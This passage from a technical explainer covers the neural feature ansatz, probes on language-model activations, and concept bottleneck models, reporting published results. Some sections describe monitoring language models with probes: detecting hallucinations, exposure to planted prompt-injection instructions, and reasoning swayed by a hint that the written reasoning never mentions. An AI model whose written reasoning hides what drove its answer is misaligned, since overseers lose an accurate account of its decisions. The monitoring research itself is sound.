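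But developers often train networks with weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. The squared weights in this network add up to 10.5. A network with one hidden unit can make the same predictions with a total of 7.2, the lowest possible. Its weights are −1.05 for distance, 1.58 for size and 1.90 for the output, and its WᵀW is exactly proportional to the AGOP, with a ratio of 0.28.

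This network satisfies the ansatz, but its hidden unit computes a multiple of the price rather than size or distance. More generally, many different sets of hidden units share the same WᵀW. The ansatz describes which input directions a layer uses without giving meaning to the individual units.

### How close the match is

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on the 121 tabular tasks they had used to test RFMs. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998. The correlation can be lower in later layers. In a smaller network that detected rosy cheeks, it was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the others.

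A correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variation in the entries unexplained. The set-up also favoured a match, because the researchers started the first layer's weights near zero and, for the tabular tasks, subtracted each layer's starting weights before computing WᵀW. They therefore tested what training had changed, which can differ from the weights the network uses. Mallinar and colleagues likewise describe the similarity as typically high but below 1, and dependent on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

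When the match is good, an auditor can estimate the first layer's matrix without seeing any weights, by changing the inputs slightly and recording how the output changes. In one of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, each image combined an ordinary photograph with a handwritten digit. The estimated matrix and the actual one both showed that the network relied mainly on the digit.

The matrices can also show how a network changes during training. A network trained on the 553 photographs from the RFM's star experiment soon classified almost all of them correctly, but only about 80% of new ones. As training continued, the weight in both matrices shifted to the star, and accuracy on new images rose to 99.4%.

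### What the proofs cover

The simplest proof by Radhakrishnan and colleagues covers a network with one training example, x, in which gradient descent trains only the first layer's weight matrix, W, starting from zero. Every update adds a matrix of the form uxᵀ, where u has one number per hidden unit, so W always has this form and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is Wᵀ times a vector, so it is a multiple of x, and its outer product with itself is also a multiple of xxᵀ. With several examples, this argument works only for the first step, because afterwards the rest of the network can respond differently to each example.

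Another of their theorems covers deep nonlinear networks, but only if the inputs are normally distributed, the later layers have random weights, and the result is averaged over infinitely many of them. The theorem holds for any first-layer weights, including untrained ones, so it does little to explain how training selects features.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, let every layer train but require the network to be linear. They prove that with L layers, WᵀW in the first layer equals the AGOP to the power 1/L if the starting weights are balanced. Balanced roughly means that adjacent layers stretch a given direction by the same amount. With weight decay, an unbalanced network approaches the same result as it trains.

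For example, suppose a unit step in one direction changes the output of a four-layer network by 16, and a unit step in another changes it by 1. If every layer scales a given direction by the same factor, each layer doubles the first direction, since 2⁴ = 16, and leaves the second unchanged. The entries for the two directions are then 4 and 1 in the first layer's WᵀW, but 256 and 1 in the AGOP. An auditor who looked only at the first layer's weights would greatly underestimate how much more sensitive the output is to the first direction.

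In Tansley and colleagues' test with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the two matrices rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. Because the similarity was already high before training, a high value afterwards does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

### Where the ansatz fails

No proof covers an ordinary nonlinear network with all its layers trained together, and counterexamples show that a fully general proof is impossible. Tansley and colleagues consider the function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). A network can compute it exactly with two hidden units, one per column, and its WᵀW is then the identity matrix. If the data are spread evenly around zero, each slope is 1 for half the examples, and both are 1 for a quarter. The AGOP therefore has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it, and no power of this matrix is proportional to the identity.

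Even so, the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89. A value that seems to support the ansatz well can therefore occur even when, as here, the AGOP links two columns that the network handles separately. Adding a third hidden unit that takes x₁ + x₂ as input but has no effect on the output would make the match perfect.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* replaces the guess with an exact formula. When training with weight decay has fully converged, the pull of the prediction error on the weights balances the pull of the penalty. Writing this balance as an equation and multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

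WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢ hᵢᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for training example i, gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ, and λ is the weight decay strength. The AGOP instead uses gradients of the output and multiplies each by itself.

In five-layer networks trained on digits and small photographs, this formula generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did at the end of training, but it matched them poorly for most of training. When the formula replaced the AGOP in an RFM, average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was almost the same, at 85.2% compared with 85.1%.

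A partial explanation for the similarity is that, for one family of kernels, both matrices are sums of the same terms, one for each pair of training examples, and differ only in how they weight the pairs. In a test on modular arithmetic, the two sets of weights were almost proportional. This suggests that the AGOP often works because it approximates the exact formula.

The same study also includes a constructed case where the approximation fails. The target is y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 examples are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 0.02 and the slopes for x₃ and x₄ are zero, so nearly all of the AGOP's weight is on the first two columns. But the network needs larger weights to compute x₃x₄, which makes the entries of WᵀW for x₃ and x₄ larger. The AGOP's cosine similarity to WᵀW was below 0.07, while the exact formula's was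 0.994.

This network has learned a strong rule that hardly ever applies to its data. An auditor who relies on an AGOP averaged over ordinary inputs could miss behaviour that appears only on rare ones, and so should also examine the weights.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a function equal to x₂ plus a very fine ripple in x₁. If the ripple is 0.1 high and has slopes of up to 10, the AGOP's entry for x₁ is about 50 times the entry for x₂. Yet a model that ignored x₁ would be wrong by at most 0.1.

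An auditor who has the weights can calculate WᵀW without either formula. The formulas are more useful for explaining how the features arose than for making them readable.

### Later layers

In the first layer of a model for tabular data, each row and column of WᵀW corresponds to a named input variable, such as "longitude". In the second layer of one of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' networks, the rows and columns correspond to 1,024 unnamed hidden units. The auditor can find out which mixtures of these units affect the output, but still has to work out what the mixtures mean.

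In classifiers, the last layers may also contain little except the answer. Late in training, a network often gives all training examples of a class nearly the same features and spaces the classes evenly apart, which researchers call neural collapse. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) reproduced this by stacking kernel fits. Each layer multiplied the data by the square root of the AGOP and then applied a random transformation. After 18 layers, the features of ten classes of photographs had almost completely collapsed. The AGOP caused all of the tightening within classes, while the random transformations partly undid it. In ordinary networks with small starting weights, the part of W that determines WᵀW also did most of the tightening. This supports the ansatz as an account of how networks separate classes,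 but it also limits what an auditor can learn, because a fully collapsed layer shows that the network classified a picture as a truck but not why.

### RFM probes on language models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, avoid the need to name hidden directions after finding them. They choose a concept first, then train an RFM to find it:

1. Collect text examples and label each one according to whether the concept is present.
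2. Run the language model on each example, and record every layer's activations at the last token, the final word or piece of a word.
3. For each layer, train an RFM to predict the label from those activations.
4. Take the top few eigenvectors of each RFM's feature matrix.
5. Measure how far each example's activations lie along these directions.
6. Join the measurements from all layers into one list, and train a final predictor on it.

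Most of their tests use Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Each layer has 4,096 activations per token, so a feature matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up only 67 MB. The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the published version covers 512 concepts. Finding the directions for one concept took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples.

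The usual alternative is a linear probe, which scores a text by a weighted sum of activations. An RFM can also find concepts that depend nonlinearly on activations. For example, a concept might be present when one activation is either very high or very low. A weighted sum can't separate both extremes from the values in between, but the slopes of a nonlinear predictor would reveal the direction, as they did for the parabola x₁². The final predictor must then also be nonlinear to use that direction.

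### How much the RFM adds

Beaglehole and colleagues tested the probes on hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. HaluEval and FAVA are benchmarks for detecting them. In the "general" test, the probes used directions learned from question answering to detect hallucinations in other text. The task in HaluEval-Wild is to sort queries that tend to cause hallucinations into six types. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression is a kind of linear probe designed for yes-or-no labels.

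| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers: RFMs, combined by an RFM | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| All layers: RFMs, combined by linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 63.7% |
| All layers: linear regression throughout | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| All layers: logistic regression throughout | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
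| Best single layer: RFM | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Best single layer: linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Best single layer: logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| Reported uncertainty, in points | ±0.1–0.5 | ±0.2–0.5 | ±3.1–4.6 | ±4.9–8.6 |

An RFM was part of the best detector on every dataset, but the margins were small. On HaluEval, the best RFM combination beat logistic regression by 0.3 points, but within a single layer, logistic regression beat the RFM by 1.2 points. On FAVA, the RFMs beat linear regression by 2.3 points, which is within the error, as are the differences on HaluEval-Wild.

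The RFM's advantage was clearest on the general test. Using a single layer, it scored 3.4 points above linear regression and 11 above logistic regression, so its directions seem to have transferred better to new kinds of text. Combining layers cut its lead over linear regression to 0.6 points.

Every kind of probe did far better on HaluEval than language models that were asked whether the text contained a hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B was right 60.0% of the time, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time. Part of this gap is probably because the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. On FAVA, GPT-4o scored 66.9%, close to the best probes.

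The pattern was similar for other concepts in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. These results are F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and are 1 for a perfect detector. For harmful content, the best method with an RFM scored 0.850, and the best without one scored 0.825. The scores were 0.909 with an RFM and 0.907 without for untruthful statements, and 0.751 with and 0.754 without for toxic messages.

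### Comparisons on newer models

In an independent test in August 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared linear probes with RFM directions in four language models. The task was to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters. Linear probes were more accurate for every model and topic. The results for the largest model, Gemma-4-31B, were as follows:

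| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 93.0% | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| RFM, top eigenvector | 93.6% | 86.8% | 77.0% |
| RFM, average of top five | 94.0% | 83.4% | 81.0% |
| Linear probe | 94.9% | 91.5% | 86.1% |
| Word frequencies, without a language model | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |

The two methods combined their layers differently, though. For the linear probes, a second predictor learned how much weight to give each layer. For the RFMs, Hazenoot and colleagues averaged the similarity between the activations and the eigenvectors, weighting every layer equally. This leaves out the final trained step of the original method, so a full RFM probe might have done better.

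The word frequencies are a useful check on all the probes. For governance, their accuracy was within half a point of the linear probe's. High accuracy can therefore come mostly from the words in a sentence, so it doesn't show that the model represents governance in some deeper way.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports the opposite ranking, with RFM probes beating linear ones at detecting when a hint has changed a model's answer. Belkin co-invented the RFM, so this isn't independent evidence. The task may also suit a nonlinear probe better than recognising a topic does.

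Nonlinearity doesn't always help. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used probes to detect whether an AI agent had read text containing planted instructions. Linear probes on a single layer did better on average than small neural networks, and adding neighbouring layers made the linear probes slightly worse. The study didn't test RFMs. Together, these comparisons are good reason for an auditor to start with a linear probe and use an RFM only if it does better on held-out examples.

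The evidence also comes from open-weight models, because a probe needs access to activations. According to UC San Diego, the researchers could not test their method on closed commercial models such as Claude.

### What a probe leaves unread

Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments show the value and limits of a probe. They gave three language models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as motivated by the hint. They kept only cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint.

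RFM probes that read the activations after the reasoning identified these cases better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the reasoning text. The advantage was smaller for Llama than for the other two models. Probes that read the activations before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A probe can therefore supply evidence that the written reasoning lacks, although a stronger model might find more in the text.

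The researchers also trained probes to recover which answer the hint had pointed to. For two of the three models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time at the end of the reasoning, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Accuracy remained high even when the model had not followed the hint, so the activations still contained the hinted answer. The model may have used that information to reject the hint, but the probes can't show this, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on have any causal role.

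To find out, an auditor has to change the activations and observe the output. Adding a concept's direction to the activations often steers the output towards that concept, but Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that steers the output towards it.

A probe also finds only the concept its labels define, and the rest of the network stays opaque. Even if every probe in a large collection gave a low score, the model's answer could still depend on something no probe was trained to detect.

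## How does a concept bottleneck separate concepts from predictions?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM), unlike a network with probes added, has no path to the answer that bypasses its named concepts.

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where the concept encoder g gives one number for each of k concepts and f is the label predictor. Every training example needs an input x, a set of concept labels c and a correct answer y. Training uses two losses:

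Concept loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

Answer loss = Σᵢ L_Y(f(concept values for example i), yᵢ)

Here i indexes the training examples and j indexes the concepts. L_C measures the error in one concept, and L_Y measures the error in the answer.

### What the label predictor receives

The three training methods differ in which loss shapes the encoder and which concept values go into f.

| Training | The encoder minimises | The label predictor learns from |
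|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept loss | True concept labels |
| Sequential | Concept loss | The finished encoder's predicted values |
| Joint | Answer loss + λ × concept loss | Predicted values that change during training |

If an encoder often misses crests, it may give crested birds an average value of 0.6 instead of 1. An independent label predictor, trained only on zeros and ones, treats 0.6 as weak evidence of a crest. A sequential predictor, trained on the encoder's outputs, can learn that 0.6 is about as high as the value gets and give it more weight. But if a person later corrects the value to 1, which is outside the range the sequential predictor usually receives, the crest may affect its prediction too much. Independent training should therefore suit a model whose concept values people will correct, while sequential training should suit one that runs without correction.

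Only joint training lets the crest value differ from its label in order to improve the prediction. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that even in a sequential model, a value such as 0.6 can carry more information than the word "crest" implies.

### Correcting one concept

Suppose a CBM must distinguish a northern cardinal from a summer tanager. Both are red, but only the cardinal has a crest and a black face. The label predictor is linear, so it scores each species by multiplying each concept value by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. It chooses the species with the higher score.

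| | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager | Encoder's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Crest | 2 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Black face | 2 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Constant | −2 | 1 | |

The photograph shows a cardinal with its crest flattened. The scores are:

- Cardinal: 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8 − 2 = −0.1
- Tanager: 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.4

The model chooses the tanager, with a probability of 82% if these are the only two options. A birdwatcher who can make out the crest changes its value from 0.1 to 1, which is called an intervention. The scores become:

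- Cardinal: 0.9 + 2 + 0.8 − 2 = 1.7
- Tanager: 0.9 − 1 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.5

The model now predicts the cardinal, with a probability of 77%. Changing "red body" from 0.9 to 1 would have added 0.1 to both scores and left the prediction unchanged. An auditor should therefore compare a concept's weights across the possible answers, because even a large weight has no effect on the choice between two species if it is the same for both.

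### The bird and knee experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the three training methods on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The other was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The label predictor was linear in the bird models and a small neural network in the knee models.

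| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| End-to-end network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

On the knee task, measured by root mean square error, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data did as well as the end-to-end network trained on all of it. On the bird task, training the encoder separately from the predictor lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points, and joint training recovered most of that loss.

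A simplified linear analysis in the same paper suggests when a bottleneck should help. Let d be the number of input columns and k the number of concepts, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With plenty of data, the independent model's avoidable error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

(σ_Y² · k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 columns, ten concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5. The analysis assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer, which is rarely certain in practice.

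The bird results also depend on an unusual choice of labels. In the original dataset, one person annotated each photograph for 312 attributes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 and used majority votes to give every photograph of a species the same labels. A picture that hides a bird's legs can therefore still have a label for leg colour, and the encoder can predict that colour only by recognising the bird from other parts of the picture. The 3.4% concept error therefore partly measures how well the encoder recognises species. The knee labels don't have this problem because they vary from one X-ray to the next.

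#### What corrections achieved

To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. In the knee-grading task, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected, as would be expected because its predictor was trained on true concept values.

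In a joint model with too little weight on the concept loss (λ = 0.01 on the knee task), replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error instead of reducing it. The label predictor had learned to use values that no longer matched the concepts' names.

Good concept accuracy didn't guarantee useful corrections either. Replacing the small neural network in the knee models with a linear label predictor left accuracy about the same but made corrections less effective. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this. An auditor who expects people to correct a model should test corrections directly.

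Correcting the bird models was also difficult because the sequential and joint label predictors received logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A corrected concept has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which has no finite logit, so the researchers used a high or low value from the training data instead. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of related concepts. Feeding probabilities to a joint model made corrections work better but raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

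In a final experiment, the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the three bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Many species share each concept, so the encoder had seen features such as black wings against many backgrounds during training, and it still got only about 7% of concepts wrong in the new scenes.

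### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of photographs is expensive, and most tasks have no such labels. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used two existing models instead of human labels. GPT-3 wrote factual sentences about each class, which served as candidate concepts. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, scored how well each sentence matched each image.

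*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the later methods for obtaining concept labels. Label-free CBMs compare image and text representations, much as CLIP scoring does, while VLG-CBM queries a vision-language model on whether each concept is present. Developers can use the resulting scores as labels to train an ordinary concept encoder, or feed them directly into a linear label predictor.

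Another approach, called post-hoc, starts from a trained network and looks for concepts in its activations. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The method then names the directions and trains a linear predictor on them. When tested on telling landbirds from waterbirds, the predictor kept only five concepts per class and was 82.8% accurate. A person could then sort these concepts by whether they were about birds or something else, such as the background. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), some post-hoc models also add the output of a side channel, a second predictor that reads the original network directly.

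Labels from a vision-language model are often wrong. Debole and colleagues therefore had experts label a small part of the data and used a Gaussian process, a close relative of kernel ridge regression, to extend those labels to similar images. Even with expert labels on only 1% of the data, their concepts were more accurate than those from methods that used the vision-language model alone. They then trained a linear label predictor on the finished concepts, so their model is a sequential CBM with a kernel method as its encoder.

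Some recent designs use ordinary text as the bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model writes a caption for each image and a separately trained classifier receives only the caption. As in independent training, the classifier's errors cannot alter the captions. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* instead trains a vision-language model to write descriptions of the concepts and reports competitive accuracy before and after corrections.

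All these methods need a good list of concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that it is often infeasible to design a list that captures everything relevant to the answer. If the list is fixed in advance, training the label predictor better cannot add the missing concepts.

### Using errors to find new concepts

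A CBM's training can also alternate between its two halves, the concepts and the label predictor, as an RFM's does. A program fits the label predictor, finds where it fails, and prompts a language model for a concept that might help. In the text versions below, the language model that measures the concepts stays frozen. Prediction errors influence which concepts it has to measure, but unlike in joint training, they don't change how it measures them.

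Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, built such a loop for text:

1. Start with no concepts.
2. Fit a linear label predictor to the current concept scores.
3. Find training texts that have similar concept scores but large prediction errors.
4. Give GPT-4 these texts and the existing concepts, and prompt it for a new concept that separates them.
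5. Use a second prompt to fix ambiguous wording.
6. Have GPT-4 score the texts on the new concept, usually as +1, 0 or −1, and refit the label predictor.
7. Keep the concept if accuracy on a random sample of 100 training texts improves by more than a set threshold. Return to step 3, for 30 rounds in all.

In their example, two restaurant reviews praise the food and the atmosphere, so each scores +1 on both existing concepts. But one reviewer complained about the limited menu and gave three stars, while the other gave five. Any predictor that uses only these concepts must give both reviews the same rating, and the best compromise, four stars, is off by one for each. A new concept, "menu variety", scores −1 for the first review and +1 for the second. With a weight of 1, it moves the predictions to three and five.

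Ludan and colleagues tested the loop on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. Three involve classifying sentiment and three involve predicting a rating, such as a number of stars. The other six cover topics such as patents and fake news.

| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Squared error on ratings | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.593 | 82.3% |
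| Text bottleneck | 89.6% | 0.671 | 74.5% |
| GPT-4, given up to ten examples | 84.0% | 0.783 | 76.5% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 0.866 | 71.8% |
| Naive Bayes on word frequencies | 64.3% | 1.781 | 49.4% |

The bottleneck nearly matched the best opaque model on sentiment but fell well behind on the other tasks. The largest gap was on fake news, where it scored 75.5%, compared with 95.0% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Sentiment suits a linear predictor because praise for the food and praise for the service add up. A claim's truth can depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum of separate scores represents that dependence poorly.

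Three of the researchers judged the concepts for six of the datasets and found that 25% duplicated an earlier concept, 15% nearly restated the prediction task, and only 1% were irrelevant. GPT-4's scores had a median correlation of 0.81 with human annotators' scores for restaurant reviews, but only 0.32 for fake news. One fake-news concept concerned fact-checking, and GPT-4 scored it confidently without an outside source to check against.

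A reader can at least see these faults. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the loop produced concepts such as "hypothesis truthfulness", which concern only one of the two sentences. Researchers already knew that this dataset contains accidental clues of that kind, but an auditor could have found them by reading the list of concepts.

The acceptance test in step 7 is weak because its 100 texts come from data the predictor was already fitted to. RFM training normally uses separate validation data to select the round. The loop is also expensive, since scoring 250 training texts on 30 candidate concepts takes up to 7,500 GPT-4 scores, and each new text then needs a score for every concept. Both *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) and *ClinStructor* (2025) give this cost as the reason the tests were so small. *ClinStructor* instead extracts all its features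 from clinical notes in one step, which is cheaper but cannot learn from errors.

### Replacing concepts as well as adding them

Ludan and colleagues' loop never removes a concept, so a poor early choice stays in the model. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, keep the number of concepts fixed and replace them one at a time. A language model first lists short phrases that describe each example, and uses the most predictive phrases to write an initial set of concepts. The loop then goes as follows:

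1. Remove one concept.
2. Take a random part of the data, such as half, and find which phrases best predict the answer once the remaining concepts are in the model.
3. Prompt the language model for several replacement concepts based on those phrases. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", for example, it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
4. Have the language model score every example on the candidates.
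5. Use the rest of the data to decide whether a candidate replaces the old concept.
6. Move on to the next concept, and go through the whole set five times.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it in step 5 is

min(1, P(held-out answers | new set) / P(held-out answers | old set))

Both probabilities also depend on the answers in the first part of the data. Suppose there are 100 held-out patients. If the new set makes each patient's actual outcome 1% more probable, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and the new concept always replaces the old one. If the new set makes each outcome 1% less probable, the ratio is about 0.37, so the new concept replaces the old one 37% of the time. If each outcome is 10% less probable, the replacement almost never happens.

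Accepting slightly worse concepts helps the search move past a mediocre set. It also produces a collection of plausible sets instead of just one, and the final model averages their predictions. If "smokes" and "has ever smoked" fit equally well, both should appear in the collection, so an auditor can see that the data don't determine which one matters.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the long-run results of this process concentrate on the best concept sets, even if the language model's proposals are inconsistent. But five passes are too few for this proof to apply, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from their experiments.

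One experiment paired real clinical notes with invented patient outcomes that depended on five facts in the notes, including smoking, alcohol use and unemployment. The language model had no information in advance about which facts mattered. With 400 notes, the method predicted the outcomes as well as a model given the true concepts. An iterative method that only added concepts did worse because it reviewed just a few errors at a time and couldn't revise its earlier choices.

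They also divided the bird dataset into 37 smaller tasks, each covering one family of birds, and hid from the language model that the labels were species.

| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing concepts | 68.0% | 61.4–74.7% |
| Neural network, last layer retrained | 66.4% | 61.3–71.6% |
| Human-labelled concepts | 65.8% | 59.1–72.5% |
| Language-model concepts, no iteration | 64.0% | 57.3–70.7% |
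| Only adding concepts | 53.8% | 46.3–61.4% |

The top four methods are too close to rank with confidence. Still, with at most ten concepts per task, the method matched a model that could use all 312 human-labelled attributes.

The most practical test added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's existing model for predicting which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. This raised the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted, so random guessing gives 0.5. With only 500 test patients, the interval around the new figure was 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the new concepts 2.5 out of 3 for relevance on average, compared with 2.1 or less for concepts and features from the other methods. Some concepts also suggested actions, such as making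 sure follow-up appointments were scheduled.

### Later versions for images

*Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan et al., 2025) extended the alternation to images with a method called Escher. It fits a CBM to CLIP scores, finds pairs of classes that the model tends to confuse, and prompts a language model for concepts that distinguish the classes in each pair. The prompt includes earlier attempts and how well they worked. In the main experiments, the loop ran for 60 rounds with up to 50 pairs in each.

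The researchers also ran versions with parts of the method removed. All the figures below are accuracies.

| Dataset | Original concepts | More concepts, no pairs | Random pairs, no history | Confused pairs, no history | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 objects | 84.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| CUB birds | 63.3% | 66.1% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
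| NABirds | 76.6% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 77.4% | 78.2% |

In the table, feedback about confused classes helped only in combination with a record of past attempts. Without that record, choosing confused pairs was no better than choosing pairs at random. On CUB, nearly all of the improvement came from prompting for differences between two species, whichever two they were. These results support a narrower conclusion than that of Sehgal and colleagues, who conclude that the feedback is essential. The starting accuracy on CUB was also oddly low. With a smaller image model and a different language model, the original concepts reached 70.9% and Escher raised this to 77.2%, a much smaller gain.

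Escher had little effect when labelled images were scarce. With eight images per class, it lowered accuracy slightly on three of five datasets. A few images give only a noisy estimate of which classes the model confuses, and the label predictor can easily overfit.

Escher's list of concepts only grows, which makes it harder to read. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a language-model agent that can also delete concepts, and keeps a record of the deleted ones so the agent doesn't propose them again. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) finds the concepts behind confusions between classes and replaces them with others from a separate list. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, this improved both the CBM and the ordinary network it was explaining. For text, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept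 Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues) adds concepts one by one using a small language model, which avoids human labels and the cost of a large model.

### AnyBottle

In October 2026, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, replaced the language model's suggestions with a numerical search. They begin with a frozen network, a sparse autoencoder that supplies thousands of unnamed concepts, and an opaque "teacher" model trained on the same network. The aim is to match the teacher's outputs with as few concepts as possible. The method starts from an empty set, or from one concept per class when there are many classes, and builds it up:

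1. Fit the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the chosen concepts plus a constant. The errors that remain are the residuals, R.
2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals, and find the parts of them that affect the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. List the unused concepts that are active in those parts.
4. Add the concept with the highest score, ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ holds concept j's activation on every input.
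5. Refit the label predictor and repeat, until it is nearly as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

For example, suppose there are three inputs and one output, with residuals of 2, −1 and −1. A concept active only on the first input, with activations (1, 0, 0), scores 2. A concept equally active on the first two inputs scores (2 − 1)/√2, or about 0.7. A concept equally active on all three inputs scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish the first input from the others.

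In its eleventh round on a dataset of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, the method added a concept for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. The method names its concepts only after choosing them. An automated agent can test a proposed name by editing images and checking whether the concept's activation changes as expected. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

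AnyBottle matched or beat the teacher's accuracy on most of six image datasets and came within two points on the others. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear predictor trained on the whole dictionary. The selection steps accounted for part of both results. Choosing concepts at random raised the average number used from 145 to 231 and widened the accuracy gap to the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

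The results on text were similar. On news topics, AnyBottle used about 94 concepts and was 90.4% accurate, the same as a linear predictor with 31,477. On sentences from medical abstracts, it used 100 concepts and scored 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for a linear predictor with 25,893.

The method also trains the label predictor to work with only the first few concepts selected, so it can stop as soon as it is confident, and an auditor has only those concepts to read. It needed two concepts to recognise one picture of a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

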